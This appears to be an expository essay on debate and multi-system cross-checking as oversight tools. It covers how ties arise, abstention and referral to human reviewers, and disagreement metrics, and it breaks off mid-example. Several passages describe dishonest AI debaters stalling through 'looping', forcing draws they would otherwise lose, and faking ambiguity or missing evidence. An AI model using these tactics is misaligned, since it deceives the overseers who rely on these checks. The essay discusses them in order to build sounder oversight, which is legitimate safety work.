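# Unresolved disagreement between AI systems as a reason to abstain and ask for human review

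## What a tie between AI systems is, and the decision it forces

People who rely on AI systems for work they cannot fully check sometimes have several systems check one another. Two language models (AI systems that read and write text) may argue over an answer in front of a judge, or several may answer the same question separately so that someone can compare the results. A tie is a disagreement that remains when the systems have used up their rounds, checks or time. Anyone who runs such a procedure needs a rule for ties. The rule is hard to write because a tie can come from a hard question, a vague question, a weak system or a dishonest system that is stalling, and these causes can look much the same from the outside.

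*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who has to check a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. One AI system, Alice, claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Another, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The person does not know what most of these words mean, so the two systems keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns one inference that she can check by its form alone. Alice cannot switch to another lemma, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

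Suppose instead that the debate reaches its limit of ten statements while Alice and Bob are still arguing over Definition 17.6. The overseer (the person responsible for accepting or rejecting what the systems produce, and often not an expert in the subject) cannot settle the point herself. She can side with Alice or with Bob, fall back on a standing rule, leave the question open, or find a mathematician. Leaving it open has the same practical effect as rejecting the proof, because nobody has accepted it. If the dispute were over a clause in a contract due to be signed on Friday, she would have the same options but would have to choose by then.

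### Why overseers set AI systems against each other

Some AI work has become too hard for a person to check alone. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human can contribute. She can demonstrate some tasks. She can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for her to notice even when the answer is explained, so she needs a second system to point them out. An alleged flaw may also be too hard for her to judge, in which case she needs a system to find flaws in the flaws. Repeating this step leads to a debate between the systems.

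*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates the problem with a physicist who has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers because her pay depends on how good they look to a layperson. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as finding training methods that use the growing abilities of AI to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is still motivated by this problem, since even an expert would have difficulty directly judging the full output of an autonomous AI agent.

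In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole set of connected statements, while the opponent needs to find only one fault in it. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, they hope training will push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

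They support the hope with a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Alice chooses a statement *x* to make *H* accept, and Bob chooses a reply *y* to make *H* reject. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With polynomially many turns, perfect play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

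Their example of counting primes shows how debate narrows a dispute. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If the debate stops after ten rounds, they still disagree about a block of 1,024 numbers, which is more than this judge can test. This is a tie, even though one debater is right and knows it. Ties don't occur in the theorem because it assumes perfect players with all the steps they need, but they can occur in practice because real debaters get fewer steps and make mistakes.

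### Three settings in which ties arise

In debate, strictly defined, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a human or another AI system, decides between them. In the standard version that Kenton and colleagues ran, the experimenters assign opposite answers to the debaters and allow three rounds. Debaters with assigned sides will disagree at the end whatever the truth is, so the overseer learns nothing from their disagreement. A tie in this version means that the judge has heard both sides and cannot choose. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, so a lasting disagreement can at least count as evidence. Irving and colleagues also suggest detecting an undecided judge by asking for her opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate is not working.

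In cross-checking, the systems don't argue with each other. Several systems examine the same question or answer, and someone compares what they say. The designer partly decides what counts as a tie. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) use five copies of one model, each told to assess an online comment from a different angle (harm, context, community norms, free expression, law). Each copy decides independently whether to keep or remove the comment, and the five count as agreeing only if at least four give the same decision. A three-to-two split is therefore a disagreement, although a simple majority vote would have settled it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a similar rule for deciding how bets on real events turned out, in which a unanimous answer from three agents goes through automatically and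 a two-to-one split goes to further review.

The third setting is a panel that discusses and votes, which much of the literature also calls debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some do not, and some add a judge, but the process usually ends with a vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debates that a judge decides from round-robin discussions that end in a majority vote, and this distinction matters for ties.

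*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical panel, in which three agents with different expert roles discuss a problem and begin voting after the third turn. If the vote is tied, they go another round. However, a tie does not always mean that the agents disagree. When the agents in the study could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, which produced a tie.

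### The possible responses

Running another round after a tie only postpones the decision. In *L-MAD* (2026), panels that answer legal questions get one extra round and then a tie-breaking vote. One way to settle a tie is to pick a winner, as that vote does. A judge who must choose a side after the last statement, however unsure, settles it the same way.

The designer can also fix a default verdict, the answer or action that stands when nobody has resolved the dispute. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), a panel that runs out of rounds without a decision adopts the first agent's solution. This is convenient but has no connection with who was right. Barnes and colleagues used a more carefully considered default, under which a debater's argument counted as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. This rule puts the burden of proof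 on the objector, which is a decision about who should bear the risk of error. They found that a dishonest debater could exploit it.

Abstention here means that the automated procedure gives no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to a single model, for any response that does not answer directly, whether it says "I don't know" or points out what is missing. Its example is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A procedure can abstain even when every system in it was confident in its answer, or when the systems themselves have no way to abstain. The prediction-market agents, for example, must answer yes or no even when their evidence contains only forecasts of the event they are supposed to confirm. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market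 Resolution* therefore proposes giving each agent the option to abstain, and sending cases with two abstentions and one yes to further review instead of letting the single vote decide.

Referral means passing a case on which the procedure has abstained to a human reviewer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for work that people and AI agents share, keeps this step separate from abstention. The agent first declares that it is abstaining and gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies. A coordinating component records the abstention and then opens a request to the appropriate person or group. For smaller questions in the middle of a task, the protocol also lets an agent attach a default that applies if the person does not reply within a set time. Every referral has some default like this, whether or not the designer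 has written it down, because reviewers are sometimes busy and a decision may be due before they reply.

### What abstaining buys

Selective prediction means answering only cases where a confidence measure passes a threshold, and abstaining on the rest. Agreement between systems can serve as the measure. The answer rate (called coverage in technical papers) is the share of cases decided without a person. The hope is that answering fewer cases lowers the error rate among those answered.

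Suppose two AI systems each judge whether ten contract clauses are enforceable. They agree on seven and disagree on three. If the first system's answer is used wherever they disagree, three of the ten answers are wrong. Two of these are on disputed clauses, and one is on a clause that both systems got wrong. The systems also report low confidence on two of the clauses they agree on, including the one they both got wrong.

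| Rule | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Clauses for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every clause | 10 of 10 | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| Refer the three disputed clauses | 7 of 10 | 1 | 14% | 3 |
| Refer the two low-confidence clauses as well | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The improvement depends on which clauses the errors fall on. If all three errors had been on clauses where the systems agreed, referring the disputed clauses would have raised the error rate from 30% to 43% (three wrong out of seven) and used three reviews. The one error left in the middle row is a wrong consensus, meaning all the systems gave the same false answer, and a rule based only on ties can't catch it. The reviewer can also be wrong, which the table doesn't account for. How far to lower the answer rate depends on how serious an error is compared with the burden of a review.

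### Warning, unfinished work, or tactic

Researchers disagree about how to treat a tie. Some see it as a sign of uncertainty that should stop the procedure. Wawer and Chudziak object that most multi-agent designs treat disagreement as a reliability problem and settle it by vote, which assumes that there is a right answer the dissenters have missed. Whether a comment is hateful may depend on which values one puts first, and then a vote hides a choice that a person ought to make. The case for stopping also extends to factual questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) takes it as well established that a system can give better guidance overall by withholding unhelpful or harmful advice, but adds that the gain is lost if users stop listening to the advice they do get.

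A second camp would try to resolve a tie by improving the procedure. If one answer is right, and lying really is harder than refuting a lie, a better procedure ought to bring that answer out, whereas a human reviewer may understand the case less well than the systems do. Irving and colleagues do want debaters to admit ignorance, but only when they can defend the admission, because a debate is useless if any question can end that way. They show how a debate can test such an admission with a dispute about who wins a long game, under a limit of 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. She then plays to delay, and Bob plays to win quickly. Her claim stands unless Bob wins within the limit.

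*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) continues the same programme with a protocol redesigned to address false arguments so intricate that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot accurately judge certain problems even when both debaters know the correct answer. That caution seems right to me, because better rules will reduce the number of ties, but the overseer will still need a rule for those that remain.

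The third camp worries that if a tie is penalized less than a defeat, training will teach systems that expect to lose to produce ties. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes one such tactic, called looping. Under one version of their rules, chance decided which debater chose the next point of dispute, and a dishonest debater could return to the same question each time it got to choose, so the debate never reached a point the judge could understand. They responded by making debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. But a penalty for ties also falls on an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong and cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge can hardly tell this debater from a dishonest one who makes the same complaint about a sound argument.

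Some of this disagreement arises because each camp has a different setting in mind. Five copies of a model that sort comments independently gain nothing by splitting three to two, so an overseer can take their split more or less at face value. A debater trained to win, however, gains by forcing a draw in a debate it would otherwise lose. A designer can usually tell which situation she is in before the first case arrives by checking whether any system's reward depends on how the dispute ends. A system with aims of its own is a harder case, because it might have reason to force or avoid a tie even when the procedure doesn't reward it for doing so.

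## Recording and measuring disagreement

A rule that sends ties to a person can act only on what the procedure records. Two teams could run the same three models on the same question and get different records because one team compared the models' first answers and the other compared their last, or because only one team counted "30 days" and "a month" as the same answer. The designer has to settle these points before the first case, starting with whether the systems choose their own answers.

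### Chosen and assigned positions

Debaters with assigned sides always disagree, so the signal to abstain has to come from the judge's credence, the probability the judge gives an answer after reading the transcript. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) assigned the debaters' answers and set aside the lowest-credence judgments at a range of cut-offs. At every cut-off, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it.

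Judges' confidence is only a rough guide to which cases need human review, though. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. If only the less confident judgments had been referred for review, about one in eight of the rest would still have been wrong.

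Disagreement is easy to misread in "open debate", a common arrangement that Kenton and colleagues tested, in which one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it. Only the first debater's choice gives information about the question, since the second would have opposed any answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes the same distinction for consultancy, between an expert assigned a side at random and one that picks its own. Kenton and colleagues also found that when the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges were less accurate if the consultant had chosen that answer itself, presumably because a model tends to choose wrong answers that look right.

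They left it to future work to study debates in which both systems choose their sides freely and may end up agreeing. A designer who prefers to assign sides can still learn whether the systems disagree by first asking each one for its own answer.

### Before, during and after the exchange

A system's answer is certain to be independent of the others' only if the system gives it before seeing theirs. Later answers reflect both the system's own view of the question and the effect of the arguments. Debate can erase early disagreement, so a record made only at the end may show unanimity where the systems were initially split. Recording only the initial answers, however, doesn't show whether the debate resolved the disagreement.

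The opening split shows how the systems answered the question separately, and the closing split shows what their discussion failed to resolve. Recording their positions after each round also shows which statement came just before a system changed its answer. This adds a little work to each round, and asking a system to restate its position may affect what it says next, so the designer should use the same wording every time.

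### When two answers are the same

Comparing answers is easy when the systems choose between options A and B, but comparing free text takes judgement. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a model that answers "3/8 million" when the reference answer is 375000, the same number. They found rule-based matching brittle for free-form answers. To compare different models' answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measured how closely the lists align. As an alternative, they used a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another.

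The choice between these methods can change the result. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, switching from embeddings to the sentence-comparison model raised the quality of the disagreement measure from 0.815 to 0.885 for one model but only from 0.900 to 0.905 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Both methods return a degree of similarity, so a designer who wants to count votes must also decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same. For contracts or doses, I would not rely on general similarity, since "30 days" and "60 days" are nearly the same phrase. Extracting the numbers and comparing them exactly is safer.

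Any comparison method's mistakes enter the record as false disagreements or false agreements. Hamidieh and colleagues used a large model to mark answers against the reference, and when they checked 100 of its marks by hand, they disagreed with fewer than 6%. That error rate is good for marking, but if two systems really differed on only 10 cases in 100, a comparison method with the same rate could add or remove about five disagreements.

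Wording can also change a system's decision. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) gave one moderation model the same posts in English and in a mix of Tamil and English, and its decision changed for 26.5% of them. Sending those posts to review reduced automatic errors but raised the review load. If two systems receive differently worded questions, some of their disagreement will come from the wording, so the record should include the exact text each one received.

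### Putting a number on disagreement

Suppose three systems read a supply contract to determine whether the supplier has to give 30 or 60 days' notice. System A assigns "30 days" a probability of 0.9, system B 0.8, and system C 0.1.

The simplest measure is the vote split, which here is two to one. It ignores how sure each system is.

A second measure starts from the average of the three probabilities, which is 0.6 for 30 days and 0.4 for 60. The entropy of these pooled probabilities is

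H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and with two answers it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. Here it is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum.

Pooling also hides whether uncertainty comes from disagreement between the systems or from uncertainty within each one. If all three systems had given "30 days" a probability of 0.6, the pooled entropy would still be 0.97 bits, although the vote would be unanimous. Subtracting the average of the systems' own entropies from the pooled entropy leaves the part due to differences between them.

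| Panel | Probability of "30 days" | Vote | Pooled entropy | Average own entropy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Hesitant | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3 to 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

For two systems, this remainder is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the scores that Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compute:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

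Both panels might be worth referring to a reviewer, but for different reasons. The divided panel gives the reviewer a disagreement to investigate, while the three systems in the hesitant panel all favor the same answer with low confidence.

In a debate with assigned sides, the judge's credence takes the place of the votes. If her final credence in "30 days" is *c*, one measure of her doubt is 1 − |2*c* − 1|, which is 1 when *c* is one half and 0 when she is certain either way. A credence of 0.55 gives a doubt of 0.9, and a credence of 0.95 gives 0.1. This measure doesn't distinguish a judge who found both arguments strong from one who understood neither.

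The last two measures need only one written answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first model's answer and work out how likely it would have been to write the same words. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Cross-model perplexity is

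CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, T is the number of tokens and p is the second model's probability. The score is 1 if the second model expected every token with certainty, and it rises as the answer becomes more surprising, which means only that the model gave it a low probability.

Suppose system A writes "30 days" as two tokens. System C gives "30" a probability of 0.1 and then "days" a probability of 0.9, so its perplexity is 1/√(0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.3. System B gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "days" the same 0.9, so its perplexity is about 1.2.

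Cross-model entropy uses the same reading of the answer but ignores which tokens the first model wrote. It averages the entropy of the second model's predictions at each position:

CME = (1/T) Σ H(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

If the rest of the probability at each position belongs to a single other token, the cross-model entropy is 0.47 bits for C and 0.60 for B. C scores lower, even though it gives the answer a low probability and B gives it a high one, because C puts most of its probability on the other token. Cross-model entropy is therefore high when the second model spreads its probability across tokens, whereas perplexity is high when the second model gives the answer a low probability. Both measures require access to token probabilities, which a designer who uses a closed commercial model may not have.

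### What a second model adds

A model's own probabilities give a measure of confidence without extra computation, so a second model is worth running only if it improves on them. The usual test is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means the warning score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

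Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They paired the models so that one answered up to 2,000 questions per benchmark and the other read the answers. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA with and without a supporting text, and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The averages below cover pairs in which the second model's accuracy was over five percentage points higher than the first's.

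| Warning signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Second model asked whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model answers too, and the answers are compared | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

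Cross-model perplexity helps most with confident errors. When OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions, its own entropy did not help detect errors (0.503). The score rose to 0.896 using the perplexity assigned to those answers by Qwen-7B, a model of the same size from another family. But on trivia without a supporting text, the answering model's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score.

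The bottom row, which matters most for a panel, shows that comparing two answers beat both of the new scores on every benchmark. Gorbett and Jana defend their scores on the grounds that they take less computation, since the second model only has to read an answer, not write one. That is a fair point for a company checking millions of replies, but it matters little when every system answers anyway. The very high figure for arithmetic also deserves less weight, because in several pairs the second model solved 90% of the problems, and a disagreement with such a model nearly always means that the weaker one is wrong.

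The last two rows also support recording each system's answer before it sees the others' work. The same second model gave a much better warning when it answered the question itself than when it judged whether the first model's answer was correct. Larger models may be better at judging answers than these were.

The cross-model scores fail when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate on that test. Perplexity can also penalise a right answer for unfamiliar phrasing. Gorbett and Jana never had a less accurate model check a more accurate one, although many overseers' tools are less accurate than the models they check.

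Hamidieh and colleagues combined the two sources of information. Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times and treating varied answers as a warning. It fails when the model repeats the same mistake. The researchers therefore sampled answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, made by different companies, and computed three quantities. A model's own uncertainty is one minus the average similarity among its own answers. Its total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the models in the panel. The disagreement term is the difference between the two.

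For example, a model that answers "30 days" every time has zero uncertainty of its own. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to the panel's, its total uncertainty is 0.6, all from disagreement.

To keep the comparison fair, both methods used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for total uncertainty and all ten from one model for self-consistency. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on each of ten tasks, with the largest gains on questions that require several documents (0.15), questions within a conversation (0.14) and German-to-English translation (0.13). Taking more samples from a single model didn't remove the difference. On TriviaQA, twenty answers from one model gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five gave between 0.84 and 0.93.

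The disagreement term was a poor guide by itself. It averaged 0.600 on TriviaQA, against 0.774 for self-consistency and 0.817 for the sum of the two. One reason is that a model that is right also disagrees with models that are wrong. The term was most useful where the model was most consistent with itself. Among the 5% of answers where the model's own uncertainty was lowest, the wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement with the other models than the right ones.

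It was least useful where a question has many good answers, as in summarising a news article, because two good summaries can differ as much as a good one and a bad one. The gains also shrink when measured only on the answers a system would actually give. When systems answered 80% of the questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on the multi-document questions and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. With only 100 questions per task, the smaller differences may be noise.

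### Whether copies of one model count

Running several copies of one model is easier than finding several good models, and Wawer and Chudziak's five-way moderation panel does this. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other companies' models with copies of the first model altered by random noise, the disagreement term still helped sometimes, but less overall.

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and it changes some answers. Khan and T had an 8-bit copy of a small model answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions and a more coarsely quantized copy read the same questions, then used disagreement between the two as a warning. They used half of the questions to choose the best coarser copy and the best disagreement score, and tested them on the other half. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, disagreement reached an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for the answering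 copy's own entropy. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.766 and 0.767.

So the second copy added almost no information to the first. In the smaller model, the disagreement score and the entropy ranked the questions in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Combining the disagreement scores with the model's own confidence still added about 0.008. This small gain vanished when Khan and T shuffled the scores among questions of the same task and similar entropy, which suggests that it was real. In another control, they replaced the rounding with random noise of the same size. The noisy copies were about as informative as the rounded one, so rounding has no special value.

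Using more copies, or more heavily quantized ones, didn't help. Votes among four 4-bit copies scored 0.574, well below entropy's 0.686 on the same questions. With a 3-bit copy, the Jensen–Shannon score fell to 0.410, which means more disagreement went with fewer errors. That copy answered almost at random, so it differed most from the confident answers, which were more often right.

Khan and T got better results by giving the same 8-bit copy the question again with the answer options shifted by one place and measuring how much probability the original answer lost. This measure scored 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger. In one case, the smaller model assigned a probability of 0.972 to a wrong answer about the characteristics of a developed country. The rougher copy gave that answer 0.961, but the 8-bit copy gave it only 0.294 after the shift.

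This leaves some hope for panels like Wawer and Chudziak's, whose five copies receive different instructions, because changing the prompt can expose an error that changing the weights leaves in place. But the models here were very small and the questions were multiple-choice, and whether five roles produce five opinions still needs to be tested. The shifted options also show that recording only votes loses useful information. For the smaller model, a yes-or-no record of whether the answer changed scored 0.657, below the model's own entropy, while the graded score from the same reading did clearly better.

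A panel also has to outperform a single model checking its own answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether the answer they had just chosen was correct. On difficult science questions, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.886 with this check, compared with 0.555 using the average log-probability of each option's tokens. On TruthfulQA, the check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667 and lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's from 0.614 to 0.494. The designer will have to measure this baseline on her own cases, because it varies so much by model and task.

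### A recording procedure

These results support a fairly simple record, which a designer can keep whatever rule she later applies to it.

1. Before the run, write down which systems take part, which of them are copies of one model, whether each chooses its position, the exact question each receives, and the test for whether two answers are the same.
2. Have each system answer alone. Store its answer, its probability for each candidate answer and its reasons, and seal them before any system sees another's work. If a system doesn't supply probabilities, ask it several times and store how often each answer comes up.
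3. After every round, ask each system for its current answer and probability. If either has changed, store the old and new values, the reason it gives and the statement that came just before the change.
4. At the end, store the final answers, the judge's credence if there is a judge, and what stopped the exchange (agreement, the round limit or the clock).

In the notice-period case, recording the reasons helps the reviewer. Suppose A and B first answer 30 days and cite clause 12, while C answers 60 and cites a later amendment. In the first round, C quotes the amendment and B switches to 60 days. A replies that nobody signed the amendment, and the debate ends there. The vote is still two to one, but the majority now favors 60 days. If the reviewer saw only the votes, she would know just that the panel was split, whereas she can see from the full record that she needs to check whether the amendment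 was signed.

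## What disagreement and agreement are each evidence of

Even with a complete record, the overseer has to decide how much a disagreement should lower her confidence in an answer and how much an agreement should raise it. Both depend on how often each system is wrong and how often the systems are wrong together. Shared errors are easy to overlook because, when two systems make the same mistake, the record shows only that they agreed.

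### Two systems and a yes/no question

Suppose two systems each judge whether 100 contract clauses are enforceable, and each is right on 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Then both are right on 64 clauses (80% of 80), both are wrong on 4 (20% of 20), and only one is right on the remaining 32.

The two systems agree on 68 of the 100 clauses and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. Agreement therefore raises the overseer's confidence in either system's answer from 80% to 94%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%, because each system is right on half of the clauses they dispute. Disagreement also exposes most errors, since each system contradicts the other on 16 of the other's 20 errors (80%).

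Suppose the systems share some of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 12 clauses instead of 4. Each still gets 80 right. They now agree on 84 clauses and are right on 72 of those (86%), and each contradicts only 8 of the other's 20 errors (40%). Disputes have fallen from 32 to 16, so an overseer who watched only that number might think the systems had improved, although neither has.

In a third pair, the errors are again independent, but one system is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. They disagree on 32 clauses in 100, as the first pair did, but the stronger system is right in 89% of those disagreements. Two systems that disagree are therefore not always equally likely to be right.

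| Accuracy of the two systems | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right | Disputes the first system gets right | First system's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80%, independent errors | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% and 80%, shared errors | 72% | 16% | 12% | 86% | 50% | 40% |
| 95% and 70%, independent errors | 66.5% | 32% | 1.5% | 98% | 89% | 70% |

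If both systems have the error rate *e*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if they always fall on the same questions), the share of one system's errors that the other exposes is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*).

In the second pair *ρ* is 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When systems are accurate, *e* is small and the result depends almost entirely on *ρ*. Two systems that are each right 99% of the time, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, still miss about half of each other's mistakes.

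For systems of unequal accuracy *a* and *b* with independent errors, the odds that the first is right in a dispute are

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

If the stronger system is right 95% of the time and the weaker one 70%, the odds that the stronger one is right in a dispute are 19 divided by 2.33, or about 8 to 1. The dispute lowers confidence in the stronger system only from 95% to 89%, which may still be enough to act on. A reviewer who received every dispute would find the stronger system right about eight times in nine. The weaker system is still useful, because it contradicts 70% of the stronger one's errors.

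Even odds can also be the wrong reading of a disagreement when the systems are equally accurate. Suppose only 5 clauses in 100 are unenforceable, and each system is right 80% of the time on both kinds of clause. If the systems disagree, their answers cancel out, and the probability that the clause is unenforceable is still 5%. When both answer "enforceable", they are right 99.7% of the time, but when both answer "unenforceable", they are right only 46% of the time, because unenforceable clauses are so rare that the systems jointly flag more enforceable clauses by mistake than unenforceable ones correctly. A rule that accepts every agreement and refers every disagreement would therefore send the reviewer clauses that are 95% likely to be enforceable, while accepting joint verdicts of "unenforceable" that are wrong more often than right.

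The same reasoning applies to larger panels. If three independent systems are each right 80% of the time on a question where yes and no are equally likely, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single system, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. Accuracy depends only on the margin, so among five systems a three-to-two majority is also right 80% of the time, and a four-to-one majority 98%. This gives some support to Wawer and Chudziak's rule that four votes out of five settle a case and three do not, although five copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

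When a question has more than two possible answers, both systems in a dispute can be wrong. If the first pair of systems faced questions with ten options, and their errors fell evenly on the nine wrong ones, both systems would be wrong in 10% of their disputes. A reviewer who only chooses between the systems' two answers can't get those cases right.

### What can cause a tie

These calculations assume that every question has a right answer and that each system finds it with a fixed probability. Some ties arise in other ways and need different responses. In the earlier supply contract example, two systems read the contract as requiring 30 days' notice and a third read it as requiring 60.

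Disagreement may mean that the systems lack a fact. If their documents don't show whether the parties signed a later amendment to a contract, each system has to guess, and the disagreement should disappear once someone supplies the signed page. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes such a case in a tool that checks computer code. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another reviewer, which could open files outside the proposed change, found that the app already handled missing products. Sometimes nobody has the fact. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) classes questions such as whether parallel universes exist as "known unknowns", and no document will settle those.

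The systems may disagree because the question is ambiguous. A contract might require 30 days' notice to change an order and 60 to end the contract, in which case "What is the notice period?" has two correct answers. The overseer can ask each system to restate the question, or ask a separate question for each meaning. If the systems agree on the answers to both narrower questions, the original wording caused the disagreement.

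A dispute about values, like those Wawer and Chudziak describe in comment moderation, remains after both of these checks. The overseer can test for one by telling both systems which value takes priority, for example free expression over protection from harm. If they then give the same answer, they disagreed only about the priority. Someone with the authority to set that priority should decide it, even if they know less about the subject than the systems do.

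Unequal ability shows in past cases with known answers, where one system is repeatedly wrong when the two disagree. A single case isn't enough to reveal it, since a weak system can write as fluently as a strong one. The past cases should be of the same kind as the current one, because a system that reads contracts well may be poor at arithmetic.

Random variation is the easiest cause to check, because the overseer can ask one system the same question again. If a model answers "30 days" in 80% of its runs, two of its runs will differ 32% of the time, the same rate as the first pair of systems above. If two runs of one system differ as often as runs of two different systems do, the overseer has no reason to attribute the disagreement to a difference between the systems.

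The last cause is dishonesty, where a system disputes an answer it has reason to think correct, or drags out a dispute it expects to lose. It is the hardest to identify because a dishonest system can imitate the other causes by claiming that a document is missing, that the question is unclear or that the matter depends on values. The overseer has to test such claims against things the system doesn't control, such as the contract and the answer the system gave before it knew the others' answers. One case is rarely enough. A run of ties on questions the system would otherwise have lost is better evidence, though a weak but honest system may produce a similar run.

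Asking again takes seconds and restating the question takes little longer, so it makes sense to do both before looking for missing documents or motives. A disagreement can also have several causes at once. For example, a vague question leaves more room for chance and gives a dishonest system an excuse.

### Questions that divide people

Ambiguous questions and disputes about values should produce ties, since both sides have a case. To test this, Radharapu and colleagues collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, drawn from moral dilemmas, contested causes, matters of taste, politics, social customs, unsolved problems and short texts open to more than one explanation. Where they had data on how people answered, they generally kept a question only if the more popular answer got at most 70% of the responses. In one example, Joe stopped to help a stranger and was late to collect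 his son from school, so a neighbour drove the boy home, and a drunk driver hit the neighbour's car. The question is whether Joe caused his son's injury.

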